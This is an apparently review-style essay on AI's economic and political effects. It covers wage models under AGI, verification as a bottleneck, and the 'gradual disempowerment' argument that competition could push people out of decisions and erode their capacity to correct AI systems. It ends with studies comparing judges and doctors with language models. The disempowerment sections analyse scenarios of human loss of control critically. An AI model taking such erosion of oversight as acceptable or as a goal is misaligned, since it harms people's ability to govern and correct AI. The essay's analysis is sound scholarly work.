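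The result also doesn't protect any particular worker, because it concerns the total. Restrepo describes two extreme paths to AGI. If a shortage of compute limits automation, employers switch gradually and wages adjust smoothly, though a given group's pay can fall for a while. If the limit is missing software, a worker whose last task can't yet be automated may earn a large premium, but she loses it suddenly when someone works out how to automate that task.

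In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident that workers gain. Restrepo's proof compares an economy with AGI to one with no automation, but ours is already partly automated. They cite research by Thompson and the labour economist David Autor, which found that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that employers would keep paying workers the value their work adds if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

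Thompson and colleagues also question the growth of compute, which Restrepo takes as given. Conventional processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. In language modelling, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. But algorithms have theoretical limits, and if both kinds of progress slowed, adding compute would raise costs proportionally. People may remain cheaper than machines for many tasks. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of visual tasks that machines could already do, which estimated that employing people for them would make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Those figures may not apply to office work. Slow progress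 would mostly postpone Restrepo's end state. In the worst case for his theory, however, investors would stop adding compute because it was no longer profitable, and people would continue to do much of the work.

### Judgement that grows more valuable

In Restrepo's model, judgement is one more kind of work, with its own α. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give it a separate role in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. In their model, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round she spots something worth improving with probability γ, which they call her *opportunity judgement*. If she does, she puts in effort, and her *implementation skill* determines how much that effort achieves; otherwise the work stops. A cognitive tool, such as design software or a language model, takes over part of the implementing, so she works less on each improvement and gains more from it.

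In the simplest version of the model, the total she can expect is

V = γM / (1 − γ),

where *M* is the net gain from each improvement. Suppose that new software raises *M* from 10 to 15. A designer with a γ of 0.5 can expect a total of 10 without the software and 15 with it. For a designer with a γ of 0.9, the totals are 90 and 135. The same software is worth 5 to one of them and 45 to the other, because the better spotter finds so many more uses for it.

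*Payoff judgement*, the ability to know what to do once the facts are in, has a less certain future. In the general model, better predictions do not always make it more valuable, even though a prediction is worth little without it. A worker may rely on the tool so heavily, and cut her own effort so much, that the work succeeds less often than before, which leaves less to apply good payoff judgement to.

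The model also predicts who gains most from AI tools. Under the particular wage formulas that Agrawal and colleagues use, a worker with half as much implementation skill as another gets twice the boost from a tool. If workers differ a lot in that skill, and not too much in opportunity judgement, early tools narrow the gaps between them. As the tools improve, differences in opportunity judgement come to matter most, and the gaps widen again. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that studies in which AI helped the weakest workers most may have captured the narrowing phase. They also cite an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024) that gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. These results fit the model if clarity depends on implementation skill and the other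 qualities depend on judgement. The experiment did not measure the two skills separately, so it does not really test the model.

Much of this depends on the assumption that the tool changes what the worker gets from each improvement but not γ, her chance of finding one. If the software also suggested what to improve, and raised γ to 0.9 for both designers, each could expect 135, and the designer who is better at spotting improvements would lose her lead.

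### Checking as the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, assumes that software can suggest what to improve. They expect AI agents to find opportunities by searching through combinations of what people already know, and to choose actions by simulating the consequences. Verification then stays scarce, because someone must still check that the output is correct and is what somebody wanted. A manager may recognise good work on sight but still be unable to look at the work of a hundred agents.

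They compare two costs for every task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (compute × accumulated knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience

Automation gets cheaper as firms add computers and data, but checking does not get cheaper in the same way, because it needs people, who gain experience slowly. Errors may show up within milliseconds, if a fault stops a program from running, or only after years, if an investment in a start-up turns out badly. A long delay is costly even if the review is quick, because whoever approved the work remains answerable for it until the outcome is known. An experienced reviewer can often spot problems early, which shortens the wait. But experience also raises her wage, and if it raises her wage faster than it speeds her up, better reviewers make checking more expensive.

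A firm automates a task if the machine costs less than a person's wage. It checks the result if checking costs less than what it is willing to spend on safety. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is cheaper** | Safe industrial zone: machines do the work and people can check it | Runaway risk zone: machines do the work and nobody checks it properly |
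| **The person is cheaper** | Human artisan zone: people do work that others can check | Pure tacit zone: people do work that others cannot affordably check |

According to the paper, chatbots and image generators spread early because users can tell within seconds whether the result is good enough. The dangerous uses are those where a firm saves wages now but the mistakes surface later, often at someone else's expense. An investment fund run by agents could report steady returns for years while accumulating the risk that eventually ruins it. How much firms spend on checking depends on who pays for such failures, so the paper recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance. It predicts that people will earn their living by deciding what machines should aim at, checking what they produce, and accepting responsibility for it.

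AI can also reduce the supply of people able to check its work. In the model, people gain experience through routine work or simulated practice, and a fixed fraction of it fades each year, so experience settles at the yearly amount of work and practice divided by that fraction. In a made-up example, routine work at a law firm adds 0.5 units of experience a year and a tenth of all experience fades, so experience settles at 5. If a reviewer's wage is $100 an hour and errors take two hours to show, a check costs 100 × 2 / 5 = $40. When software takes over most of the junior lawyers' routine work, the yearly gain drops to 0.2, experience settles at 2, and the same check costs $100. If the firm will spend no more than $60 on a check, it stops checking, even though the software is no worse.

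No single firm has much reason to prevent this, since a junior it trains may leave to check contracts for a competitor. The paper cites falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations as an early sign, and proposes simulated practice to replace the lost work. It also notes that this remedy is limited, because a machine can learn any task that can be simulated perfectly. Senior staff face a different problem, because their corrections train the software, as the bank staff's overrides did, yet an expert who refuses to supply them will probably see a rival sell similar ones instead.

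### Where the accounts part

Agrawal and colleagues treat judgement as something a person brings to the tool. In their account, full automation requires someone to specify the judgement in advance. Better tools may make full automation less likely, because they make a person's judgement on the spot more valuable. Catalini, Hui and Wu object that this advantage shrinks as machines learn to supply flexible judgement too. The two groups disagree about whether better machines leave the human contribution to judgement untouched. Assuming they do is a fair approximation for software that waits to be told what to work on, but it is much harder to defend for agents that choose their own next step.

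The objection could also apply to verification. If a machine can learn from experts which action to take, it might also learn from them which results to reject. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* replies that a checker with the same training as the worker will have the same blind spots, so using AI to check AI creates false confidence. The worry is reasonable, but the paper assumes the size of the effect and does not estimate it. When AI does the checking, the paper's model multiplies the rate at which machines drift from people's intentions by a penalty "much greater than one". Human reviewers share blind spots too, particularly if they trained at the same firm.

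Part of the result also comes from how the model defines human verification. Once somebody turns a check into a test that a computer can run, it counts as execution in the model. Under this definition, human verification covers only what no machine can yet check, so machines can never take it over. It can only shrink, and the interesting question is how far.

The same paper argues, against Restrepo, that people would be missed, because unchecked machines consume real resources to make things that only look useful. Restrepo's equation assumes that compute which matches human labour does the work properly. If checking is just more computing, the compute it uses belongs in α. Wages would then have a higher ceiling, but labour's share of income would still shrink towards zero. If some essential checking needs a person however much compute is available, α for that work is infinite, his assumption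 about AGI fails, and the pay of the people who do it would keep rising as the economy grew. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a finite amount of compute could do every essential check.

### Paying for a person

The models so far treat a counselling session as the same product whoever gives it. But some buyers want a person, as chess audiences do, and that could support wages even if machines did everything else better. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where no amount of compute can replace an athlete, so the price of compute doesn't limit what athletes earn. Restrepo's superhuman therapist would suit a patient who wants to get well better than one who wants another person to know what happened to him. Many people who pay for therapy probably want both.

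Thompson and colleagues don't think such work would prevent the rest of what Restrepo describes. The economy can grow without limit if machines take over enough tasks, even if sport stays human. The effect on labour's share of income depends on how people spend their money as they get richer. Suppose total income is 1,000 and people spend 5% of it on services they want from a human being. Those workers earn 50. If growing compute raises income to 10,000 and people still spend 5%, the workers earn 500, and labour's share never falls below 5%. If people still spend only 50, the share drops to 0.5% and keeps falling as income grows. Thompson and colleagues note that people have shifted their spending towards healthcare, education and entertainment as their incomes have risen. This looks encouraging for labour, but for most of that time only people could provide these services, so the shift doesn't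 show whether buyers would choose a human over a machine.

Clients' preference for humans also doesn't protect workers' pay from competition with other humans. A client may happily pay $40 for an hour with a human counsellor when a machine costs 50 cents, but if a million displaced office workers retrain as counsellors, the price will fall, possibly a long way.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* expects human work to become a luxury. Live theatre and handmade goods would sell at a premium because they can't be mass-produced, and customers would pay for another person's attention. Sellers would need proof that a person did the work, and the paper suggests tamper-proof digital records. Luxuries probably could not support most of the workforce, since part of their appeal is that most people do not have them. This kind of pay would not necessarily preserve human thinking either, because a counsellor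 whose clients pay for her company rather than her advice could take every word she says from a machine.

### What would count against each model

Comparative advantage is arithmetic, so no observation could refute it, but the models that build on it make claims about the world that could be false.

Restrepo offers no test of his theory, but his assumptions imply some. He would be wrong if machines could not do some kind of essential work, however much compute they had. Pay for that work would then rise along with output, long after machines had taken over all other work. He would also be wrong if the world's compute stopped growing. A steady labour share today is not evidence against him, because machines do not yet do all the bottleneck work. If they did, and labour's share still held steady as compute grew, that would be strong evidence against his theory.

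Agrawal and colleagues' model allows wage gaps to narrow first and widen later, so changes in those gaps are not enough to test it. A better test would measure how good people are at spotting opportunities, give them progressively better tools, and compare their gains. If the good spotters gained no more than the poor ones, the model's central claim would be false for those tools. The most likely cause would be that the tools had begun to spot opportunities themselves.

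The argument that verification will remain the bottleneck would be wrong if the cost of checking work fell as fast as the cost of doing it. That could happen if AI reviewers caught AI workers' mistakes as reliably as experienced people do, including in work whose results take years to appear. Even if verification does remain the bottleneck, the prediction about junior posts could be wrong. People who had never done the routine work might still check it well, perhaps because they had spent the time reviewing machines' mistakes instead. A law firm could test this by giving the same flawed contracts to lawyers trained in each way and counting the errors each group catches.

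## Arguments that competition pushes people out of decisions

The economic models predict what people will earn, and most don't cover who will run things. Some writers on AI risk argue that the competition that lowers pay for human work would also take decisions away from people, even if no machine tried to seize power and hardly anybody wanted the result. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this process and described it at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They use the term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them.

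### Four premises and a furniture firm

Versions of the argument differ, but most of them need four premises:

1. In some areas, AI decides better, faster or more cheaply than people do.
2. Organisations that delegate these decisions to AI gain on those that do not, so the others must follow or shrink.
3. After a while, taking the decisions back becomes very costly.
4. Institutions that no longer need people's work and thinking stop answering to people.

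If all four hold, people lose effective influence over their societies, even if they keep formal authority such as the right to vote.

An invented firm that sells garden furniture shows how the steps connect. It has annual sales of $100 million and costs of $97 million. Every Monday its buyer chooses suppliers and sets prices. The firm's rivals let AI agents do both jobs around the clock, which saves each of them $2 million a year, and competition between them brings prices down by 2%. The firm has to match those prices, so its sales fall to $98 million and its profit falls from $3 million to $1 million. The owner now has a strong reason to install the software, even if she admires her buyer's judgement.

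Five years later, the software changes thousands of prices a day, and most suppliers deal only with other firms' software. The buyer has retired and nobody has learned his job. The owner can still switch the system off, but she would have no one to do the work. AI has also taken over most other jobs in the town. When local firms needed staff, they had a reason to treat them well, and the council had a reason to keep the schools good. Those reasons are gone, although the owner still signs the accounts and the residents still elect the council.

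Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one premise in a chain like this is not evidence for the next. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is only 41%.

### Why it matters that institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues say that people have two ways to keep institutions serving them. People act openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do the work and thinking that institutions run on, so an institution that neglects people too badly harms itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than people realise, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

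Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and pay for labour equals about 60% of it. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they work. If AI did the work, households would have less to spend unless governments redistributed a great deal of money, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. AI systems would also take over many decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers.

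Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks losing their loyalty. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its taxpayers.

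The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what circulates, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harmed.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can influence each other for bad purposes as easily as for good ones. The state can restrain business, for instance, but the tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A firm that profits from automation can likewise spend some of the profit on lobbying for more automation. Even a successful government intervention may only move the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could afford food, but they would rely on the government for that income when it no longer needed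 anything from them.

Disempowerment could be *relative* or, more severely, *absolute*. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but machines make a growing share of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways flourishing while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. Rising incomes would be evidence against absolute disempowerment, but not for or against relative disempowerment, because incomes could rise with or without it.

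### When deciding for oneself means doing worse

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) applies the argument to private life and assumes that the AI acts in people's best interests. In this scenario, people let it choose their jobs, partners and dinner because it chooses well. Eventually, anyone who insists on deciding for herself has to accept a worse outcome. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of an adult's affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years and kept touring during that time.

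Self-driving cars provide a good objection. Krook cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. If the difference is that large, a person who insists on driving endangers others for the sake of her own freedom. Krook answers by imagining a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the weather is bad. But a car could drive itself and still let its owner decide whether to make the trip.

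Krook's dilemma also depends on a definition of "outcome" that leaves out the value of having chosen for oneself. But he holds that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. If he is right, a woman who chooses a slightly worse job for herself has not done worse overall, and her choice isn't illogical.

Pressure from other people could still force the dilemma on her. If insurers charged human drivers three times as much, or employers hired only through AI agents, deciding for herself would cost her money however much she valued it. Krook does assume that society will come to resist human decision-making, but he has little direct evidence for this forecast. His comparison also leaves out that Spears needed a judge to release her, whereas someone who follows an app's advice can stop tomorrow if she can still manage without it.

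### How far and how fast delegation would spread

Both premises are empirical. The first is already true in a few areas, such as choosing chess moves. Kulveit and colleagues support the second mainly by reasoning about incentives. In addition to better decisions, they cite the low cost of copying AI systems, and the social security contributions and safety standards that employers must meet for people but not for software. They do not compare how firms that delegated decisions to AI fared with how other firms did.

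In the furniture example, the pressure comes from thin profits. If the firm had earned $30 million on the same sales, the rivals' software would still have cost it $2 million, but the owner could have kept her buyer for as long as she liked. Courts and government departments don't lose customers to rivals, although states compete with one another for wealth and military power. The second premise will therefore probably become true of some institutions long before others, and may never become true of some.

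A firm may also do best by giving its buyer an AI assistant and leaving him in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with such teams of humans and AI before they compete with fully autonomous AI. The buyer would keep his job but might lose influence over decisions. The paper warns that these teams could outcompete unaided people even if the teams' output reflected human values less well.

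Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about claims made for AI, expect slower change and more human control. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, developing it into products, and the spread of those products through society. He also stresses the large gap between AI models and useful products. In the furniture trade, once a model can compare suppliers, someone must still build a product that works with the firm's stock records, the first customers must find out where it fails, and the industry must then change its contracts and routines. At each stage, managers, insurers and regulators can decide what to leave to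 the software.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI can take effect slowly and still be different in kind from past technologies. This is fair, and the argument about disempowerment doesn't depend on speed. Slow adoption alone would only postpone disempowerment, although it would give people time to notice the trend and pass laws.

The argument depends on how far progress goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The first of the argument's four premises requires AI to decide better only in some areas, but the fourth requires institutions to need people for almost nothing. If progress stopped after AI had taken over purchasing and pricing but not management, policing or medicine, firms and governments would still need a great many people. Competition might then have eliminated buyers'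 jobs without removing the population's influence.

### Whether people could take decisions back

People have always delegated decisions. Patients let surgeons decide where to cut, and shareholders let executives run companies, without losing control of their lives or property. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may still hold effective decision rights, be able to replace the AI system, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment would require people to lose every realistic way of restoring their influence.

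*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition might push people out of decisions. Once AI-run operations set the pace of business, firms need more AI just to keep up, and their staff lose the skills to take over again. The paper compares the result to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without enormous harm. However, people still control the grid. Governments regulate it, and engineers replace one power station at a time. Likewise, a furniture firm could depend on purchasing software and still change its instructions or buy a different program.

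To use that freedom well, though, the firm needs somebody who can tell when the instructions are bad. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it might not have anyone, because if people expect AI to take over a job, firms stop training staff for it and students stop preparing for it, even before the software is good enough.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to put dates on such a loss in governments. Sahoo imagines AI systems that decide which news people see and favour whatever grabs attention. Officials respond by moving money and analysts from preventing disasters to managing the latest crisis. Human deliberation comes to look slow, so officials delegate more to AI, and the staff who could have challenged its recommendations get out of practice. The AI systems keep following the values people originally gave them, even after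 the public has changed its mind. Elections continue, but the winners only approve what the AI systems recommend.

Sahoo's model tracks *C*, the capacity of human institutions to contest and change what AI recommends:

C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − α)

*D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes the capacity, and α is an extra loss that applies only when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. A government that delegated everything and left its capacity unused would therefore lose 17% of it a year and have about 16% left after a decade. In his simulations, recovery becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years. With other values for δ and α, this happens after anywhere from 8 to 50 years.

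Sahoo concludes that such a point is not an artefact of the particular numbers, because one appears under every setting he tried. But decline is built into the equation. The bracket can never exceed 1, so capacity can stay level or fall, but hiring and training cannot raise it. If a government restored 4% of its original capacity each year, capacity under complete delegation and disuse would settle at about 24% of its starting level instead of falling towards zero. If the government delegated only half its decisions and kept its staff in practice, the 4% restored would offset the 4% lost each year, and capacity would not fall.

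Sahoo doubts that governments would pay to rebuild expertise, because it has to compete with the latest emergency for money. His evidence is the American federal budget, where, by his classification, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. He says this was a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the federal budget runs to trillions. The percentages do make sense as prevention's share of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even so, the fall took place without advanced AI, and the size of a budget doesn't measure how well officials can judge. Sahoo himself says that one country's record is not enough evidence.

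His proposed remedies do not depend on his dates. He would protect the budgets of bodies that work on prevention. He would also require people to deliberate over the most important choices, even if AI would choose better, so that they don't lose the ability. He warns that a formal right to object can make matters worse if objections rarely succeed, because it makes the system look more accountable than it is.

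Researchers can already study whether organisations lose abilities they stop using, but the claim that this loss would become irreversible across a whole society is conjecture.

### Whether institutions would stop answering to people

The fourth premise is the most speculative, because no state has ever been able to do without its people. The comparison with oil states gives it some support, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that well-established institutions can survive a windfall. Governments also already answer to people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do not serve in the army and pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. Defenders of the premise could reply that pensioners are the parents of workers, and that workers expect to retire. Neither example shows how much influence a vote would have in a state that needed nobody's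 work.

AI could also give people more influence. A tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer could have AI read a 600-page planning file overnight and draft an objection. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for using AI to help citizens reason together. It also warns that citizens who let AI form their opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves. It advises making the help optional and having the AI offer several options instead of one recommendation.

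Kulveit and colleagues also want AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep pace with machine competitors, so the disagreement is about how much such help could achieve. The developer in the planning dispute will have AI too, but he already had lawyers, so the tenants probably gain more from it than he does. This gives them more influence, as long as the council still has a reason to listen. But good advice can't replace bargaining power. An AI system might tell factory workers exactly when to strike, but the strike will achieve nothing if the factory no longer needs them.

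### Whether rivals can agree on limits

If competition pushes people out of decisions, an obvious remedy is a rule that binds every competitor. For example, if the law required every furniture firm to have a person choose its suppliers, an owner could keep her buyer without giving domestic rivals an advantage. A legislature would probably have to make the rule, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals on prices and purchasing.

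Kulveit and colleagues favour such rules, along with taxes on AI revenue, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. A firm could comply on paper by having its buyer approve 500 of the software's choices in an hour. Foreign firms might not have to comply at all, so countries that protected human decisions could fall behind those that did not. Even with these gaps, a rule can slow a process that depends on momentum, and it could keep some buyers practised at making decisions.

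Agreement is hardest between armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary halt to dangerous AI development would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They would rely instead on the threat of sabotage against any state that tried to dominate the others through AI. Their objection concerns AI development, but limits on delegating decisions to AI could be even harder to verify, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether an officer thought about a target before approving it.

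*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more hopeful about agreements, but it acknowledges that human control may shrink so subtly that people give up their authority before anyone notices. It calls for a formal definition of disempowerment and methods to detect it early, such as studies that follow the same institutions over time.

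## Tests of machine judgement against human judgement

The argument about disempowerment assumes that machines decide better than people in some areas. Psychologists were testing a version of that premise long before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a patient would recover. The clinicians could use everything they knew about the person, while the formulas only combined a few recorded facts, giving each a fixed weight. In nearly every study, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

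William Grove and colleagues later pooled 136 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, which still favours using the formula because it costs almost nothing to apply.

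### Why simple formulas did well

People weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, while a formula weighs them the same way every time. Suppose an admissions tutor means to count exam marks twice as heavily as references. Ann has 70 for her exams and 90 for her references, while Ben has 80 and 72. With those weights, Ben wins by 77.3 to 76.7. But after reading a charming letter about Ann, the tutor counts the two equally, and Ann wins by 80 to 76. Either weighting might be sensible, but a tutor who switches between them will rank some candidates wrongly whichever is right.

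A formula's weights can also come from records of how earlier cases turned out, whereas people tend to give too much weight to the information that stands out most. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, reports that judges seem to do this when they set bail.

Meehl saw an exception when a person knows a relevant fact that the formula leaves out. A formula may correctly predict that a certain professor goes to the cinema every Tuesday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning can do better. However, people think they have found such exceptions too often. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview, which should have helped them if they had used their extra knowledge well. The exception also gives people less of an advantage than it used to, because a language model can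 read about a broken leg in the notes, while Meehl's formulas had no way to include it.

All these studies compared predictions, which could later be checked against whether the patient recovered. No later outcome can prove a court's ruling right, so researchers who want to test legal judgement write a case in which the law supports one outcome, then vary details that should or should not affect the ruling.

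### Judges and language models on the same cases

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges an appeal in an international war-crimes case. Each judge saw one of four versions, which varied in whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the trial court's decision agreed with a precedent, an earlier ruling on a similar question. The rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants, while the precedent, which was weak, had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like.

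Spamann (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, reports a similar result from a larger experiment with 299 judges from seven countries. Precedent had a barely detectable effect on them, smaller than that of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. But Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the original case to 91 students at elite American law schools. Unlike the federal judges, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

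Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago then put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that the model decided as the students had. Asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, or telling it to consider sympathy, did not make it decide more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, says GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary infers that this formalism, or strict adherence to legal rules, is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. A few failed prompts can't show that, and the model's training could explain the result just as well.

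For their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used a newer model, GPT-5, and a more ordinary dispute. The case came from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. The experiment varied which party was more sympathetic, where the accident happened, and whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. The choice of court changed the kind of law the judge had to apply, as the French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which favours the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

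GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases, which is close to chance. Not all language models apply the law so strictly, however. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech trade report, lists scores ranging from 100% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for GPT-4.1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92%.

| Case | Who decided | Did the law affect the decision? | Did sympathy? |
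|---|---|---|---|
| War-crimes appeal | 31 federal judges | Not detectably | Strongly |
| War-crimes appeal | 91 law students | Strongly | No |
| War-crimes appeal | GPT-4o | Strongly | No |
| Car accident | 61 federal judges | Weakly at best; 52% correct | No |
| Car accident | GPT-5 | Yes; 100% correct | No |

### Error or wisdom

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), a conversation between a sitting bankruptcy judge and a law professor, Norton and Rapoport quote their view that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. Posner and Saran also argue that a model that decides like a student must be worse than professional judges, unless students are better judges than professionals.

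The comparison with students is weak evidence that experience made the professionals wiser about when to follow precedent. Professionals may be better judges overall because they handle witnesses well and know how trials go wrong, and still be worse than students at following precedent. To show that experience had made them wiser about this, one would need to look at when they departed from the law.

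If judges depart from the law to avoid injustice, their departures should depend on something relevant to justice. In the war-crimes appeal they depended on the defendant's character, which many people would want an appeal court to ignore. In the car-accident case the judges did not favour the more sympathetic party. Spamann and Klerman, summarising *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* for Lutzi (2023), report some bias towards plaintiffs under both kinds of law. They also report that judges who should have used South Dakota's flexible standard tended to apply the older rule based on the place of the accident, which looks more like habit than an attempt to avoid injustice.

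Some of the departures may still have been legitimate. A standard allows discretion, so a judge in the South Dakota version could reasonably have disagreed with Klerman and Spamann about the correct answer. Wyoming's rule allows much less, yet Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that it constrained judges more. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, the judges occasionally made plain mistakes of fact or law.

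None of this shows that GPT-5 would judge well when a rule leads to an outrageous result, because the car-accident case did not involve one. Suppose a lease allows eviction if the rent is a day late, and the tenant missed the date because she was in a coma. A better test would mix cases like hers, in which nearly everyone agrees that the rule should be set aside, with cases in which it should be followed, and count how often the judge departs from the rule in each group. A wise judge would depart from it often in the first group and rarely in the second, while a careless judge would do so about equally often in both.

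Judges can also object to a rule without breaking it. Norton says that if the law requires a bad result she will "hold my nose and do it", though she might add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider. The figures of 52% and 100% count only decisions, so they don't distinguish a judge who followed a rule under protest from one who followed it gladly. A protest would appear only in written reasons, such as those Spamann and Klöhn collected in the war-crimes experiment.

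GPT-5's perfect score also means something different from a perfect score by 61 judges, because all of GPT-5's decisions came from one system. If an update led it to misread Wyoming's rule, it might get every Wyoming case wrong at once. Models that apply a clear rule consistently can also be inconsistent when they have to weigh evidence. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases and changed the order of the evidence for and against the accused. The order affected GPT-4o's verdicts and, less strongly, GPT-5.2's. Asking for a provisional view of guilt part-way through also made a difference, and careful prompting did not reliably remove either effect.

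In the April lecture Posner gave three reasons why AI is unlikely to replace judges soon. One is that the reasons a model offers may not be what produced its decision. This is true, but it was also true of the judges in the war-crimes experiment, whose opinions left out the factor that influenced them most. Another is that AI learns from the "official story" of the law, the reasoning that courts publish. If judges' opinions rarely admit to sympathy, a model that learned from them would treat sympathy as irrelevant, just as GPT-4o did. The third is that judges belong to a hierarchy of courts that answers to political and social pressure. A test of individual decisions can't measure this, because it concerns the place of judges in government.

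### Diagnosis on difficult published cases

In medicine the right answer is often easier to establish. The widest gap between machine and doctor in the survey by Margondai and colleagues comes from a 2025 study by Nori and colleagues, who used 304 case conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine. A system that coordinated several AI roles correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of cases, depending on its setup, while 21 doctors averaged 20%.

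Margondai and colleagues point out that the doctors were generalists and that the researchers did not let them use a search engine or consult a colleague. In practice, a family doctor with such a patient would look things up, order tests and send the patient to a specialist. The 20% therefore measures what generalists can do alone with the hardest cases in medicine. The study was a preprint by researchers with ties to Microsoft, whose system they were testing.

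The choice of cases matters as much as the rules. Journals publish cases because they are unusual, so a test made up of them rewards suspecting rare diseases. In an ordinary clinic, the same habit could send hundreds of people with simple headaches for brain scans. A doctor who considers common causes first may do well by her own patients even though she will do badly on the journal cases. Researchers would have to include patients with simple headaches and count the needless scans to find out which approach is better overall.

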